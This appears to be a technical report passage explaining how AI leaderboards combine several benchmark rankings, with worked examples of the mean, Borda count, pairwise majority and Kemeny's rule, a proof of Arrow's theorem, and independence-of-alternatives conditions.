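# Combining AI benchmark rankings into one leaderboard: Arrow's theorem, Kemeny's rule and what the choice of rule decides

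## From a table of benchmark scores to one ranking

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems together with a method of marking the answers to give each model a score, often the percentage of questions it got right. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level, spread over 57 subjects. A leaderboard is a public list of models, best first. The scores settle the order when a leaderboard covers one benchmark, but when it covers several, it needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the results into one ranking of models. Two reasonable rules can put different models at the top of the same table of scores. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have worked on a closely related problem since the eighteenth century, with voters in place of benchmarks and candidates in place of models.

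Leaderboards that span many benchmarks are fairly recent. For a long time a typical model did one job, such as sorting photographs into categories, and one benchmark could measure it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces the change to models that people can prompt to attempt nearly any task. Collections such as BIG-Bench and HELM therefore combine many tests. The literature calls the parts of such a collection tasks, datasets or scenarios. The problem of combining them is the same whether the parts are the 57 subjects of MMLU or MMLU and a dozen unrelated tests. This report therefore uses "benchmark" for any part that has its own column of scores.

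People usually consult a leaderboard to decide something, which is a reason to rank the models and not just print the whole table of scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers want to know whether a new system improves on the old ones, and that practitioners use leaderboards to pick a system for their own purposes. Rank also has commercial value. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it correlates with adoption. There is also a scientific reason to care more about order than about scores. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, but the order of the models often does. For example, popular image classifiers rank largely the same on CIFAR-10, a small set of pictures in ten classes, as on the much larger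 ImageNet. This finding is about single-task benchmarks, and the institute warns that rankings that merge many tasks do not have the same stability.

Some researchers prefer not to force a complete ranking. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, agree that benchmarking is often done only to produce a ranking, with the scores as a means to it. But on any one test problem they count an algorithm as better than another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and they leave every other pair unordered. This cautious standard would leave every pair of models unordered if it were applied across the seven benchmarks in the table below.

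### Models as candidates, benchmarks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024) draw an explicit analogy with elections in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, and Rofin and colleagues had already built their method on the same analogy. Models are the candidates and benchmarks are the voters. Each benchmark's ballot is the list of models sorted by their scores on it. The collection of these rankings, one per benchmark, is the profile. Any method for counting ranked ballots can then turn the profile into a group decision, in many cases a full leaderboard.

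The voters need not be benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats the metrics within a single benchmark, such as accuracy and response time, as voters. On LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots from their users' votes, the voters are people, so nothing else has to stand in for them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) studies that case. Unlike a user, a benchmark has no preferences and no stake in the result. A later section, "How benchmarks differ from voters", discusses whether election theory still applies under those conditions. Until then, treating benchmarks as voters is a working assumption.

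A ranking records that one model beat another on a benchmark, but not by how much. An ordinal rule uses only these rankings, so two tables of scores that order the models the same way on every benchmark always produce the same leaderboard. A cardinal rule uses the scores themselves. Zhang and Hardt classify BIG-Bench as cardinal because it ranks models by average accuracy. They classify HELM as ordinal because at the time it compared models by how often one ranked above another.

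### One table, three leaders

Suppose that three models, A, B and C, take seven benchmarks. The scores are invented, and chosen to pull the rules apart.

| Benchmark | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 79 | 80 | 82 | C, B, A |
| 5 and 6 (each) | 74 | 75 | 70 | B, A, C |
| 7 | 60 | 30 | 20 | A, B, C |

The usual rule is the arithmetic mean, which is a model's total score divided by the number of benchmarks. A's total is 4 × 79 + 2 × 74 + 60 = 524, so its mean over the seven benchmarks is 74.9. B's total is 500, with a mean of 71.4, and C's is 488, with a mean of 69.7. The mean therefore ranks A first, B second and C third, although A comes last on four benchmarks and B outscores it on six.

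A has the highest mean because it leads B by 30 points on benchmark 7 and trails by only one point on each of the other six. If A had scored 35 on benchmark 7 instead of 60, B would have had the highest mean. The order of the three models on every benchmark would have stayed the same, so the result under any ordinal rule would have too.

The Borda count gives a model one point for each model it beats on each benchmark and ranks models by total points. With three models, first place on a benchmark is worth two points, second place one and last place none. C gets two points on each of the first four benchmarks and none on the rest, for a total of 8. B gets one point on each of the first four, two each on benchmarks 5 and 6, and one on benchmark 7, for a total of 9. A has 4. The Borda ranking is therefore B, C, A.

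Leaderboards more often report this as a mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over benchmarks. Each model here has fourteen comparisons, two on each benchmark. B wins nine of them (64%), C eight (57%) and A four (29%). In general, with n models and m benchmarks and no tied scores,

mean win rate = Borda points / (m × (n − 1)).

The divisor is the same for every model, so the two rules produce the same ranking, as Gordienko and colleagues point out in their study of benchmark rigging. Some papers divide by n, and some also count a model's comparison with itself, which changes the percentages but not the order.

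Pairwise majority compares the models two at a time and ranks one above another if it does better on more benchmarks. C beats B on benchmarks 1 to 4 and loses on the other three, so it wins 4 to 3. C also beats A 4 to 3, and B beats A 6 to 1, so the ranking is C, B, A. C is a Condorcet winner, which is a model that beats every other model by pairwise majority.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
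| Arithmetic mean (score) | 74.9 | 71.4 | 69.7 | A, B, C |
| Borda count (points) | 4 | 9 | 8 | B, C, A |
| Pairwise majority (rivals beaten) | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |

Unlike the mean and the Borda count, pairwise majority may fail to produce a ranking. This happens in a majority cycle, where most voters put A above B, most put B above C and most put C above A. Gordienko and colleagues, in *Beyond Arrow*, found a cycle in HELM's records for the Formal Logic subject of MMLU, with accuracy, response time and output length as the three voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Each metric ranks the three models, but no single ranking agrees with all three majorities.

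The three leaderboards for the invented table disagree about more than first place. The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of models that they put in opposite order. For n models, it runs from 0, when the rankings are identical, to n(n − 1)/2, when one is the reverse of the other. Ranking by the mean gives A, B, C and pairwise majority gives C, B, A, so the distance between them is 3, the maximum for three models. The Borda ranking is at distance 1 from the majority ranking and 2 from the ranking by the mean. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the benchmarks' rankings.

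### What each rule rewards

Under the mean, a large lead on any one benchmark can outweigh narrow losses on many others. Rofin and colleagues say it is not obvious that a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another. Still, a user who needs whatever benchmark 7 tests, where B and C score 30 and 20, has good reason to choose A. Whether a 30-point gap on that benchmark should count thirty times as much as a one-point gap on benchmark 1 depends on what the scores measure.

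The Borda count favours a model that ranks reasonably high on nearly every benchmark. B wins under this rule, although it comes first on only two benchmarks, because it is never last and the rule treats the step from first to second as equal to the step from second to third. Pairwise majority favours a model that beats each rival on more benchmarks than it loses. C wins under this rule because it beats both rivals on four of the seven benchmarks, the narrowest possible majority, even though it comes last on the other three.

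The two ordinal rules differ in how they treat the size of a victory. A model's Borda total is the sum of its wins against each rival. B has 6 wins against A and 3 against C, for a total of 9, while C has 4 against each, for a total of 8. B's 6-to-1 win over A therefore puts it above C in the Borda count, whereas under pairwise majority the size of that win makes no difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example of the same split, with 21 voters and four candidates. The Condorcet winner beats each of the other three candidates head to head, but it beats the Borda winner by only 11 votes to 10 and gets 38 Borda points to the other's 44. Specialists still disagree about which should win. Mathias Risse and Steven Brams have argued for the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett for the Borda winner. Their dispute doesn't directly support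 using the mean, because ranked ballots contain no scores to average.

### A short history

Both ideas are older than the people they are named after. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, finds election by pairwise contests in the work of the Catalan mathematician Ramon Llull, one of whose texts dates from 1299, and the Borda count in a scheme that Nicholas of Cusa proposed in 1434 for choosing the Holy Roman emperor. Later writers forgot both. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French military engineer, presented his count to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770, and the Academy published it in 1784, in its volume for 1781. The Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's secretary, replied in his *Essai* of 1785, which describes the majority cycle and a candidate who beats all others.

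Three years later Condorcet found a sharper objection. In his example, as McLean reports it, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40, but Paul wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101 because he does better than Peter against Jack. Condorcet thought it was wrong to let Jack decide between the other two. Model A has the same effect on B and C in the table above. B scores higher than C in the Borda count, but without A, C would lead B by 4 points to 3.

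Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) and Duncan Black, among others, continued to compare one procedure with another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, Kenneth Arrow, in 1950 and 1951, instead started with requirements and asked which procedures meet them. His theorem shows that, with three or more candidates, no ordinal rule meets all of a short list of reasonable requirements. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, in work published in 1962, started with axioms for the distance between two rankings, which made it possible to treat aggregation as a search for the ranking nearest to all the others.

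Statisticians applied these methods to algorithms well before language-model leaderboards existed. In *Deriving Consensus Rankings from Benchmarking Experiments*, Hornik and Meyer (2006) observed that when researchers attempted an overall analysis of such experiments, it was typically heuristic. They proposed ranking machine-learning algorithms by the order with the smallest average Kemeny–Snell distance to the results on the individual datasets, and tried this on a comparison involving support vector machines, a family of methods for classification and regression. In *Domain-Based Benchmark Experiments* (2012), Manuel Eugster and colleagues also analysed a whole collection of datasets jointly instead of judging algorithms one dataset at a time.

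In *Analyzing the BBOB Results by Means of Benchmarking Concepts* (2015), Mersmann, Preuss and colleagues studied optimization algorithms, which search for the best value of a function, using data from two rounds of an open competition with 64 entries. They did not recommend any single consensus method for general use, because each gives up some desirable property to secure another. They still thought a consensus ranking was worth computing, since it gives some idea of which algorithms deserve a closer look and which perform rather poorly.

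## Arrow's theorem and what it rules out for a leaderboard

Mersmann and colleagues declined to recommend a single consensus method because each one gives up some desirable property. Arrow's theorem proves that every ordinal rule must give up at least one of five modest-looking requirements. An example Condorcet published in 1785 shows the problem with only three voters and three candidates.

### Condorcet's cycle

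With benchmarks as the voters, the example looks like this:

| Benchmark | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Benchmarks 1 and 3 rank A above B, benchmarks 1 and 2 rank B above C, and benchmarks 2 and 3 rank C above A. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle. Whichever model goes first on the leaderboard, two of the three benchmarks rank another model above it. The cycle in HELM's records for Formal Logic has the same pattern.

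An obvious reply is to drop pairwise majority and use some other rule. Arrow's theorem limits how much that can help.

### The conditions and the theorem

The conditions below are Arrow's, in the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem*, translated to a fixed list of models and a fixed list of benchmarks.

*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to accept every possible profile. There are 13 ways to order three models if ties are allowed, so three benchmarks can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Arrow imposed the condition because people choose a rule before they know the preferences it will have to combine. Leaderboard organisers similarly publish their rule before the results come in, and a coding benchmark may turn out to reverse the order of a legal one.

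*Social ordering* requires the result always to be a complete and transitive ranking. Complete means that for any two models, the leaderboard either puts one above the other or ties them. Transitive means that if A is at least as high as B, and B is at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C. A cycle is not transitive, so the organisers could not publish it as a ranked list.

*Weak Pareto* requires the leaderboard to rank A above B if every benchmark does. Listing the newest models first would break this condition if an older model beat a newer one on every benchmark.

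*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires the leaderboard's order of A and B to depend only on how the benchmarks order A and B. More exactly, if each benchmark orders A and B the same way in two profiles over the same models, the leaderboard must also order them the same way in both. Suppose the organisers find a mistake in how they ran model C, and its scores fall when they rerun it. The scores of A and B have not changed, so the leaderboard must keep A and B in the same order.

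*Non-dictatorship* requires that the leaderboard not follow any single benchmark on every pair of models regardless of the results on the others. Sorting by MMLU and using the other benchmarks only to break ties fails this condition. The definition covers every possible set of benchmark rankings, so a benchmark isn't a dictator just because it matches the final ranking in one table.

Arrow's theorem is that with at least three models and at least two benchmarks, no ordinal rule meets all five conditions, because any rule that meets the four besides non-dictatorship is a dictatorship. With only two models, pairwise majority meets all five, and with only one benchmark, weak Pareto alone makes that benchmark a dictator.

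Condorcet's profile helps show how the conditions conflict. The three models look equally good there, so suppose a rule ties them. Benchmarks 1 and 3 put A above B, and benchmark 2 puts B above A. By IIA, A and B must then tie in every profile with that same split. Likewise, B and C must tie whenever benchmarks 1 and 2 put B above C and benchmark 3 puts C above B. Now consider a profile in which benchmark 1 has the order A, B, C, benchmark 2 has B, A, C, and benchmark 3 has A, C, B. Both splits are unchanged, so A ties with B and B ties with C, and by transitivity A ties with C. But all three benchmarks put A above C, so by weak Pareto the leaderboard must too. A rule that ties the three models in Condorcet's profile therefore violates at least one of the conditions.

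### A proof in four steps

The general proof below follows the first of three in Geanakoplos (2005), *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. It takes any rule that meets the other four conditions and shows that one benchmark is a dictator. To keep the proof short, we assume that no benchmark has tied scores, though the leaderboard may have ties. The argument with tied scores is much the same. X, Y and Z stand for any three models.

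Step 1 shows that a model ranked first or last on every benchmark is first or last on the leaderboard. Suppose every benchmark ranks X either first or last, perhaps half of them each way. If X were not alone at the top or bottom of the leaderboard, there would be two other models, Y and Z, with Y at least as high as X and X at least as high as Z. Now move Z above Y on every benchmark. X is at one end of each ranking, so this can be done without changing the order of X and Y or of X and Z on any benchmark. By IIA, the leaderboard still has Y at least as high as X and X at least as high as Z, so by transitivity Y is at least as high as Z. But every benchmark now ranks Z above Y, so by weak Pareto the leaderboard must also rank Z above Y, a contradiction.

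Step 2 is to show that some benchmark can move X from the bottom of the leaderboard to the top. Start with X last on every benchmark, so that by weak Pareto it is last on the leaderboard. Then move X from last to first on one benchmark at a time, leaving the other models in order. At the end X is first on every benchmark and therefore first on the leaderboard. So at some benchmark, k, X leaves the bottom of the leaderboard for the first time. By step 1 it cannot land between other models, so it goes straight to the top. Let profile I be the profile just before this change and profile II the one just after it.

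Step 3 shows that benchmark k decides every pair that does not include X. Suppose that k puts Y above Z, and that the other benchmarks order Y and Z in any way. To get profile III from profile II, we move Y above X on benchmark k and keep Z below X. On the other benchmarks, we leave X where it is and put Y and Z in whichever order we want.

| Profile | Benchmarks before k | Benchmark k | Benchmarks after k | Leaderboard |
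|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | X first | X last | X last | X last |
| II | X first | X first | X last | X first |
| III | X first | Y above X above Z | X last | Y above X above Z |

The last cell of the table follows from IIA. Every benchmark orders X and Y in profile III as it does in profile I, where X is at the bottom of the leaderboard, so the leaderboard for profile III puts Y above X. Every benchmark orders X and Z as it does in profile II, where X is at the top, so the leaderboard for profile III puts X above Z. By transitivity, it puts Y above Z. This holds however the other benchmarks order Y and Z, so by IIA the leaderboard puts Y above Z whenever k does.

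Step 4 shows that benchmark k also decides the pairs that include X. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with Z in the role of X gives a benchmark that decides every pair without Z, including X and Y. This benchmark must be k, because only k's ranking changed between profiles I and II, and the leaderboard's order of X and Y reversed. If another benchmark decided that pair, the order would have stayed the same. Since Y could be any model other than X, k decides every pair and is therefore a dictator.

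Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, formalises this proof and another of Geanakoplos's so that a computer can check each step.

### What each rule gives up

One invented example shows how four familiar rules fail. Seven benchmarks rank three models, A, B and C. The organisers then discover a mistake that had inflated C's scores, run C again, and find that it comes last on all seven.

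| Benchmarks | Before the rerun | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 3, 4 and 5 | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| 6 and 7 | C, A, B | A, B, C |

A is ahead of B on benchmarks 1, 2, 6 and 7 both before and after the rerun, and B is ahead of A on the other three. Under the Borda count, B has 8 points before, C has 7 and A has 6. Afterwards, A has 11, B has 10 and C has none. So A overtakes B, although neither model's results have changed.

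Kemeny's rule also reverses the order of A and B after the rerun. Before the rerun, the ranking B, C, A has the smallest total Kendall distance to the seven benchmark rankings, at 8, and the next best ranking has 10. Afterwards, A, B, C is the nearest ranking, with a total of 3.

Pairwise majority puts A above B by 4 to 3 both before and after the rerun, as IIA requires. But before the rerun, B also beats C by 5 to 2 and C beats A by 5 to 2, so the majorities form a cycle and produce no ranking. Sorting by benchmark 1 alone produces A, B, C both times. It avoids both problems, but only by ignoring the other six benchmarks.

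| Rule | Complete, transitive ranking | Weak Pareto | IIA | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count, mean win rate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kemeny's rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranking by one benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alphabetical order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All of these rules work on every profile, though Kemeny's rule sometimes produces a tie between several rankings and then needs a tie-breaker. By Arrow's theorem, any other ordinal rule that works on every profile would also have at least one "No" in its row.

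Relaxing a condition slightly does not help much either. For example, we could require "above" to be transitive but not ties, so that A can tie with B and B with C while A is above C. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that this only replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For a leaderboard, the oligarchy would be a fixed group of benchmarks. If all of them rank A above B, the leaderboard does too, and if any of them ranks B above A, the leaderboard cannot rank A above B.

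### Rerunning a model and adding one

Arrow's IIA compares two profiles over the same models, as in the rerun of C. More often, a new model enters a leaderboard or an old one leaves, and some of the others change places. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) defines a separate condition for each case. Fixed-candidate IIA is Arrow's condition. Variable-candidate IIA requires the leaderboard to order A and B the same way for any two profiles in which each benchmark ranks A and B the same way, even if the other models differ.

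A rule can meet Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and still let a new entrant change the order of the existing models. A contrived rule might rank by benchmark 1 when the number of models is odd and by benchmark 2 when it is even. For any fixed list of models, one benchmark decides the whole ranking, so the rule is a dictatorship and meets IIA. But adding one model switches the benchmark, which can reorder the whole leaderboard.

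If adding or removing models never changes how a rule orders the others, the rule must satisfy Arrow's independence condition. Suppose each benchmark orders A and B the same way in two profiles over the same models. Removing every other model turns both profiles into the same two-model profile, for which the rule gives a single result. By assumption, the removal did not change the order of A and B, so the rule must have ordered them the same way in both original profiles.

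Holliday and Pacuit prove Arrow's theorem under each condition. With fixed-candidate IIA, every list of three or more models has a dictator, but different lists may have different dictators. With variable-candidate IIA, a given set of benchmarks has the same dictator for all lists.

The Borda count fails both conditions. In the seven-benchmark example, B led A by 8 points to 6 before the rerun, but removing C would have put A ahead of B by 4 points to 3.

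Arrow is partly responsible for people confusing the two conditions. To motivate IIA, he imagined a candidate dying after the voters had filed their ballots, and argued that the votes should be counted as if that candidate's name were not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the example doesn't seem to fit IIA, which is about what happens when preferences change, because nobody's preferences have changed. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another, but Bordes and Tideman disagreed in 1991. Holliday and Pacuit think the passage supports at most the procedure of striking the name from the ballots before counting. That can be done as easily with the Borda count as with any other rule.

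Leaderboard organisers face the same choice when a developer retires a model. If they hide its row but still count wins against it, the remaining models keep their order. If they delete its results and recount, the Borda ranking of the others may change. Under a rule that satisfies variable-candidate IIA, both procedures always rank the remaining models the same way.

### Arrow's theorem for lists of models

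Another difficulty in applying the theorem to benchmarks is that Arrow's profiles represent preferences the same voters might have had about the same candidates. A benchmark normally has just one ranking of a given set of models, so it is not obvious where the other profiles come from. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they apply the theorem to criteria for choosing between scientific theories.

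Zhang and Hardt's version of the theorem varies the models. It covers all lists of at least three models, and its conditions refer to positions on the list. Their IIA condition applies to any two lists and any two positions. If each benchmark orders the models in those positions the same way in both lists, the leaderboard must also order them the same way in both lists.

This condition covers two cases. If the two lists have the same length but contain different models, the second list stands in for Arrow's second profile. If the second list is the first with a model added at the end, the condition requires the leaderboard to be stable when a new model enters.

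In this version, X and Y are labels for whichever models occupy two positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reading non-standard and advises against it because some later social choice theory would not make sense under it. It also acknowledges that a theorem remains a theorem however its terms are interpreted. The reading seems harmless for leaderboards, where the usual rules don't depend on which model is which.

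A more demanding assumption is that for every possible profile, some list of models produces it. Zhang and Hardt point out that this fails if all the benchmarks are copies of one another, since their rankings are then always the same. They also require at least three benchmarks, although two are enough for the theorem.

The paper's example of the failure ranks models by win rate on nine benchmarks. Four benchmarks have the order 1, 2, 3, three have 2, 3, 1, and two have 3, 1, 2. In Borda points, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 each, and model 3 has 7. Now add model 4, which ranks immediately below model 2 on every benchmark. The orders become 1, 2, 4, 3 on four benchmarks, 2, 4, 3, 1 on three, and 3, 1, 2, 4 on two. Model 2 now has 19 points and model 1 has 16. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, which does not affect the order.) Adding model 4 has put model 2 ahead of model 1, even though model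 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine benchmarks.

### Whether IIA is a reasonable demand

Many leaderboards use mean win rate, so in practice IIA is often the condition they violate. How much this matters depends on whether C's results are evidence about how A and B compare.

In the seven-benchmark example, they arguably do. Before the rerun, C ranks between B and A on the three benchmarks that B wins, while A and B are next to each other on the four that A wins. This suggests that B's wins are bigger than A's. An ordinal rule has no scores to measure the gaps with, so the number of models in between is a rough substitute. But that number depends on which other models are on the list, so adding ten near-copies of C would make B's wins look far bigger without any new evidence about A or B.

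Arrow defended IIA on the grounds that society can learn people's preferences among the options available to it, but not their preferences about unavailable ones. This argument carries little weight for a leaderboard, where C's scores are as public as A's. Gerry Mackie argues that people have used the word "irrelevant" in more than one sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the American presidential election of 2000. It seems right that a comparison of Bush and Gore should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but IIA also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

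Holliday and Pacuit reject IIA for another reason. They argue that a narrow majority for A over B may be enough to conclude that A defeats B when the profile is coherent, but not when the same majority is part of a cycle. Their rule, Split Cycle, discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. Before the rerun of C, it discards A's 4-to-3 win over B. B still defeats C and C still defeats A, so B is the only undefeated model. But B does not defeat A, so the rule's results need not form a transitive ranking. Split Cycle would be a reasonable way to name a leader, but it does not by itself produce the full ordered list that a leaderboard usually shows.

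### What the theorem leaves open

A "No" in the table of rules means that the rule breaks the condition for at least one profile or pair of profiles, so the rule may still cause no trouble on a given table of scores. If all the benchmarks agree, every rule in the table except alphabetical order returns their common ranking. In the previous section's invented table, where the benchmarks disagree a good deal, pairwise majority still produces a ranking without a cycle. One set of results can't show a violation of IIA, because the condition compares two sets.

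The theorem also does not measure how often problems occur. Zhang and Hardt describe it as not quantitative, which is why they measured the instability of real leaderboards. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues doubt that unrestricted domain is a reasonable assumption for benchmarks, since metrics behave in systematic ways. They note that the theorem does not apply directly where some profiles cannot occur. Under certain restrictions on the profiles, pairwise majority meets all the other conditions. But pointing out that some profiles are far-fetched does not show that the theorem fails to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical proof needs the full variety of profiles only over some three of the alternatives.

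Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. Under the arithmetic mean, the order of A and B depends only on their own scores, so neither a rerun of C nor a new entrant can change it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the mean uses scores, which contain information that the rankings don't. The mean can therefore reverse the order of two models while every benchmark's ranking stays the same. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that, even with numerical scores, the impossibility returns if one voter's numbers can't be compared with another's, so avoiding it on a leaderboard depends on whether a point on one benchmark is comparable to a point on another.

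## Kemeny's rule and the Borda count

Kemeny's rule and the Borda count always return a complete ranking. Both violate IIA, but to different degrees, and they can rank different models first even when the benchmarks contain no majority cycle. There are serious theoretical arguments for each.

### A Kemeny ranking by hand

Let r be any ranking of the models, and let r₁, r₂, …, r_m be the rankings on the m benchmarks. With d for the Kendall distance, Kemeny's rule selects the r with the smallest total disagreement

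K(r) = d(r, r₁) + d(r, r₂) + … + d(r, r_m).

We can compute K(r) by counting, for each pair of models, the benchmarks that order the pair the other way from r, then adding up these counts.

Take the nine benchmarks of Zhang and Hardt's example, before the fourth model arrives, and call the models L1, L2 and L3. Four benchmarks have the order L1, L2, L3, three have L2, L3, L1, and two have L3, L1, L2. L1 beats L2 by 6 to 3, L2 beats L3 by 7 to 2, and L3 beats L1 by 5 to 4, which is a cycle. There are six possible rankings:

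| Ranking | Disagreement on L1 and L2 | On L2 and L3 | On L1 and L3 | K(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, L3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| L2, L3, L1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| L2, L1, L3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| L3, L1, L2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| L1, L3, L2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| L3, L2, L1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

The Kemeny ranking is L1, L2, L3. It goes against only the weakest of the three majorities, the 5-to-4 win of L3 over L1.

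Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, uses a second form of the rule that makes this easier to see. Every ranking must disagree with at least the minority on each pair, which here gives a minimum total of 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. Each majority that a ranking overrides adds its winning margin to that total. L1, L2, L3 overrides L3's majority over L1, which has a margin of 1, for a total of 10. L2, L3, L1 overrides L1's majority over L2, which has a margin of 3, for a total of 12. So if the majorities form no cycle and there are no ties, the Kemeny ranking is the ranking by pairwise majority, because it overrides none of them. In the first section's table of seven benchmarks, that ranking is C, B, A.

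According to Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Kemeny proposed two ways to find a consensus and left the choice open. The median ranking minimises the sum of the distances, and the mean ranking minimises the sum of their squares. The two differ in the first section's table. C, B, A has the smallest sum of distances, at 7, but B, C, A has the smallest sum of squares, at 10 against 17 for C, B, A. B, C, A is also the Borda ranking, and the same thing happens in Young and Levenglick's own example. They preferred the median because it always puts a Condorcet winner first, and "Kemeny's rule" now means the median.

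### What happens when a model leaves

Suppose the developer of L2 withdraws it from the nine-benchmark leaderboard. Kemeny's rule had ranked L1 first and L3 last, but it now ranks L3 above L1, because L3 beats L1 on five of the nine benchmarks. Kemeny's rule therefore violates the variable-candidate version of IIA as well as Arrow's.

It matters that L2 was in the middle of the ranking. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) describes a weaker condition that Peyton Young introduced in 1988 as local IIA. It requires that removing the first or last model in the final ranking leave the order of the others unchanged. Kemeny's rule meets this condition. Suppose that after the last model is removed, some other order of the remaining models has a smaller total disagreement. Putting the removed model back at the bottom of that order adds the same disagreement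 as before, since it is below all the others either way. The new full ranking would then have a smaller total than the Kemeny ranking, which is impossible. The same argument applies to removing the first model.

Barring ties, the top ten of a Kemeny leaderboard is also the Kemeny ranking of those ten models alone. This follows from removing the last model repeatedly. An organiser can therefore delete obsolete models from the bottom without changing the order of the models above them.

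The Borda count does not guarantee this. In the first section's table, deleting A changes the leader from B to C, even though A was in last place. This happens because benchmarks 5 and 6 have the order B, A, C, so each gives B two more points than C when A is included, but only one more when A is deleted. Kemeny's rule gives the ranking C, B, A before the deletion and C, B after it.

Local IIA gives only limited protection. If three near-copies of L3 are added to the nine benchmarks, each ranked right next to L3 on every benchmark, then putting L1 above L3 and its copies overrides four margins of 1, for a total of 4. Kemeny's rule instead overrides L1's single margin of 3 over L2, so the leader changes from L1 to L2. Boehmer and colleagues list both Kemeny's rule and the Borda count among the rules that fail independence of clones, the condition that near-copies should not affect the result.

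Baldwin's method is a simple repair for the Borda count's trouble with last-placed models. It ranks the model with the lowest Borda total last, deletes it, recounts the totals for the remaining models, and repeats. In the first section's table, it deletes A and then B, which gives the ranking C, B, A. On the nine benchmarks it gives L1, L2, L3. Both rankings match those from Kemeny's rule. A Condorcet winner always comes first under Baldwin's method, because it wins more than half of its comparisons against each rival. This keeps its Borda total above average in every round, so it is never deleted. The method is easy to run, but different ways of breaking ties can produce quite different rankings, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to work out which positions a model could end up in.

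### Young and Levenglick's theorem

The best-known argument for Kemeny's rule is that it is the only rule with a certain set of three properties. Young and Levenglick consider rules that return one ranking, or several if there is a tie. The three properties they use, stated in terms of models and benchmarks, are as follows.

*Neutrality* requires the rule to treat all models alike. If two models exchange names throughout the profile, they exchange places in the result.

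*Consistency* requires that if the rule's results for two separate groups of benchmarks have any rankings in common, its result for all the benchmarks together is exactly those rankings. For example, if the coding benchmarks and the reasoning benchmarks each produce the same single ranking, the two groups together must produce it too.

Under the *Condorcet condition*, if more benchmarks put model A above model B than B above A, no selected ranking may place B immediately above A. If the benchmarks split evenly and A and B are adjacent in a selected ranking, swapping them must give another selected ranking.

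Kemeny's rule is provably the only rule that is neutral, consistent and Condorcet. These three conditions together imply that all benchmarks count equally, so this does not need to be assumed separately.

Kemeny's rule meets the Condorcet condition because, if B were immediately above A against the majority, swapping them would lower the total disagreement without changing the order of any other pair. On the nine benchmarks, the Kemeny ranking puts L1 above L3 against the majority, but the condition allows this because L2 is between them. The condition also guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first, since otherwise some model would be immediately above it.

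Consistency as defined here does not cover two groups that agree on the leader but disagree further down. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) calls Young and Levenglick's condition reinforcement and uses consistency for a stronger condition, which Kemeny's rule fails. The distinction matters because no rule can always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one and also be consistent in its choice of a leader. Young and Levenglick prove a version of this, and *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) shows that five voters are enough to produce the conflict for rules that treat all voters and all candidates alike.

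An example with two groups of benchmarks shows this. The first group has two benchmarks, with the orders A, B, C and B, A, C. The second has the three benchmarks of Condorcet's cycle: A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. In the first group, A and B are in the same position, so a fair rule has to name both as leaders or neither. In the second, all three models are in the same position, so they must tie. If the rule were consistent about leaders, the five benchmarks together would have the same leaders as the first group. But on the five benchmarks, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2 and is the only Condorcet winner.

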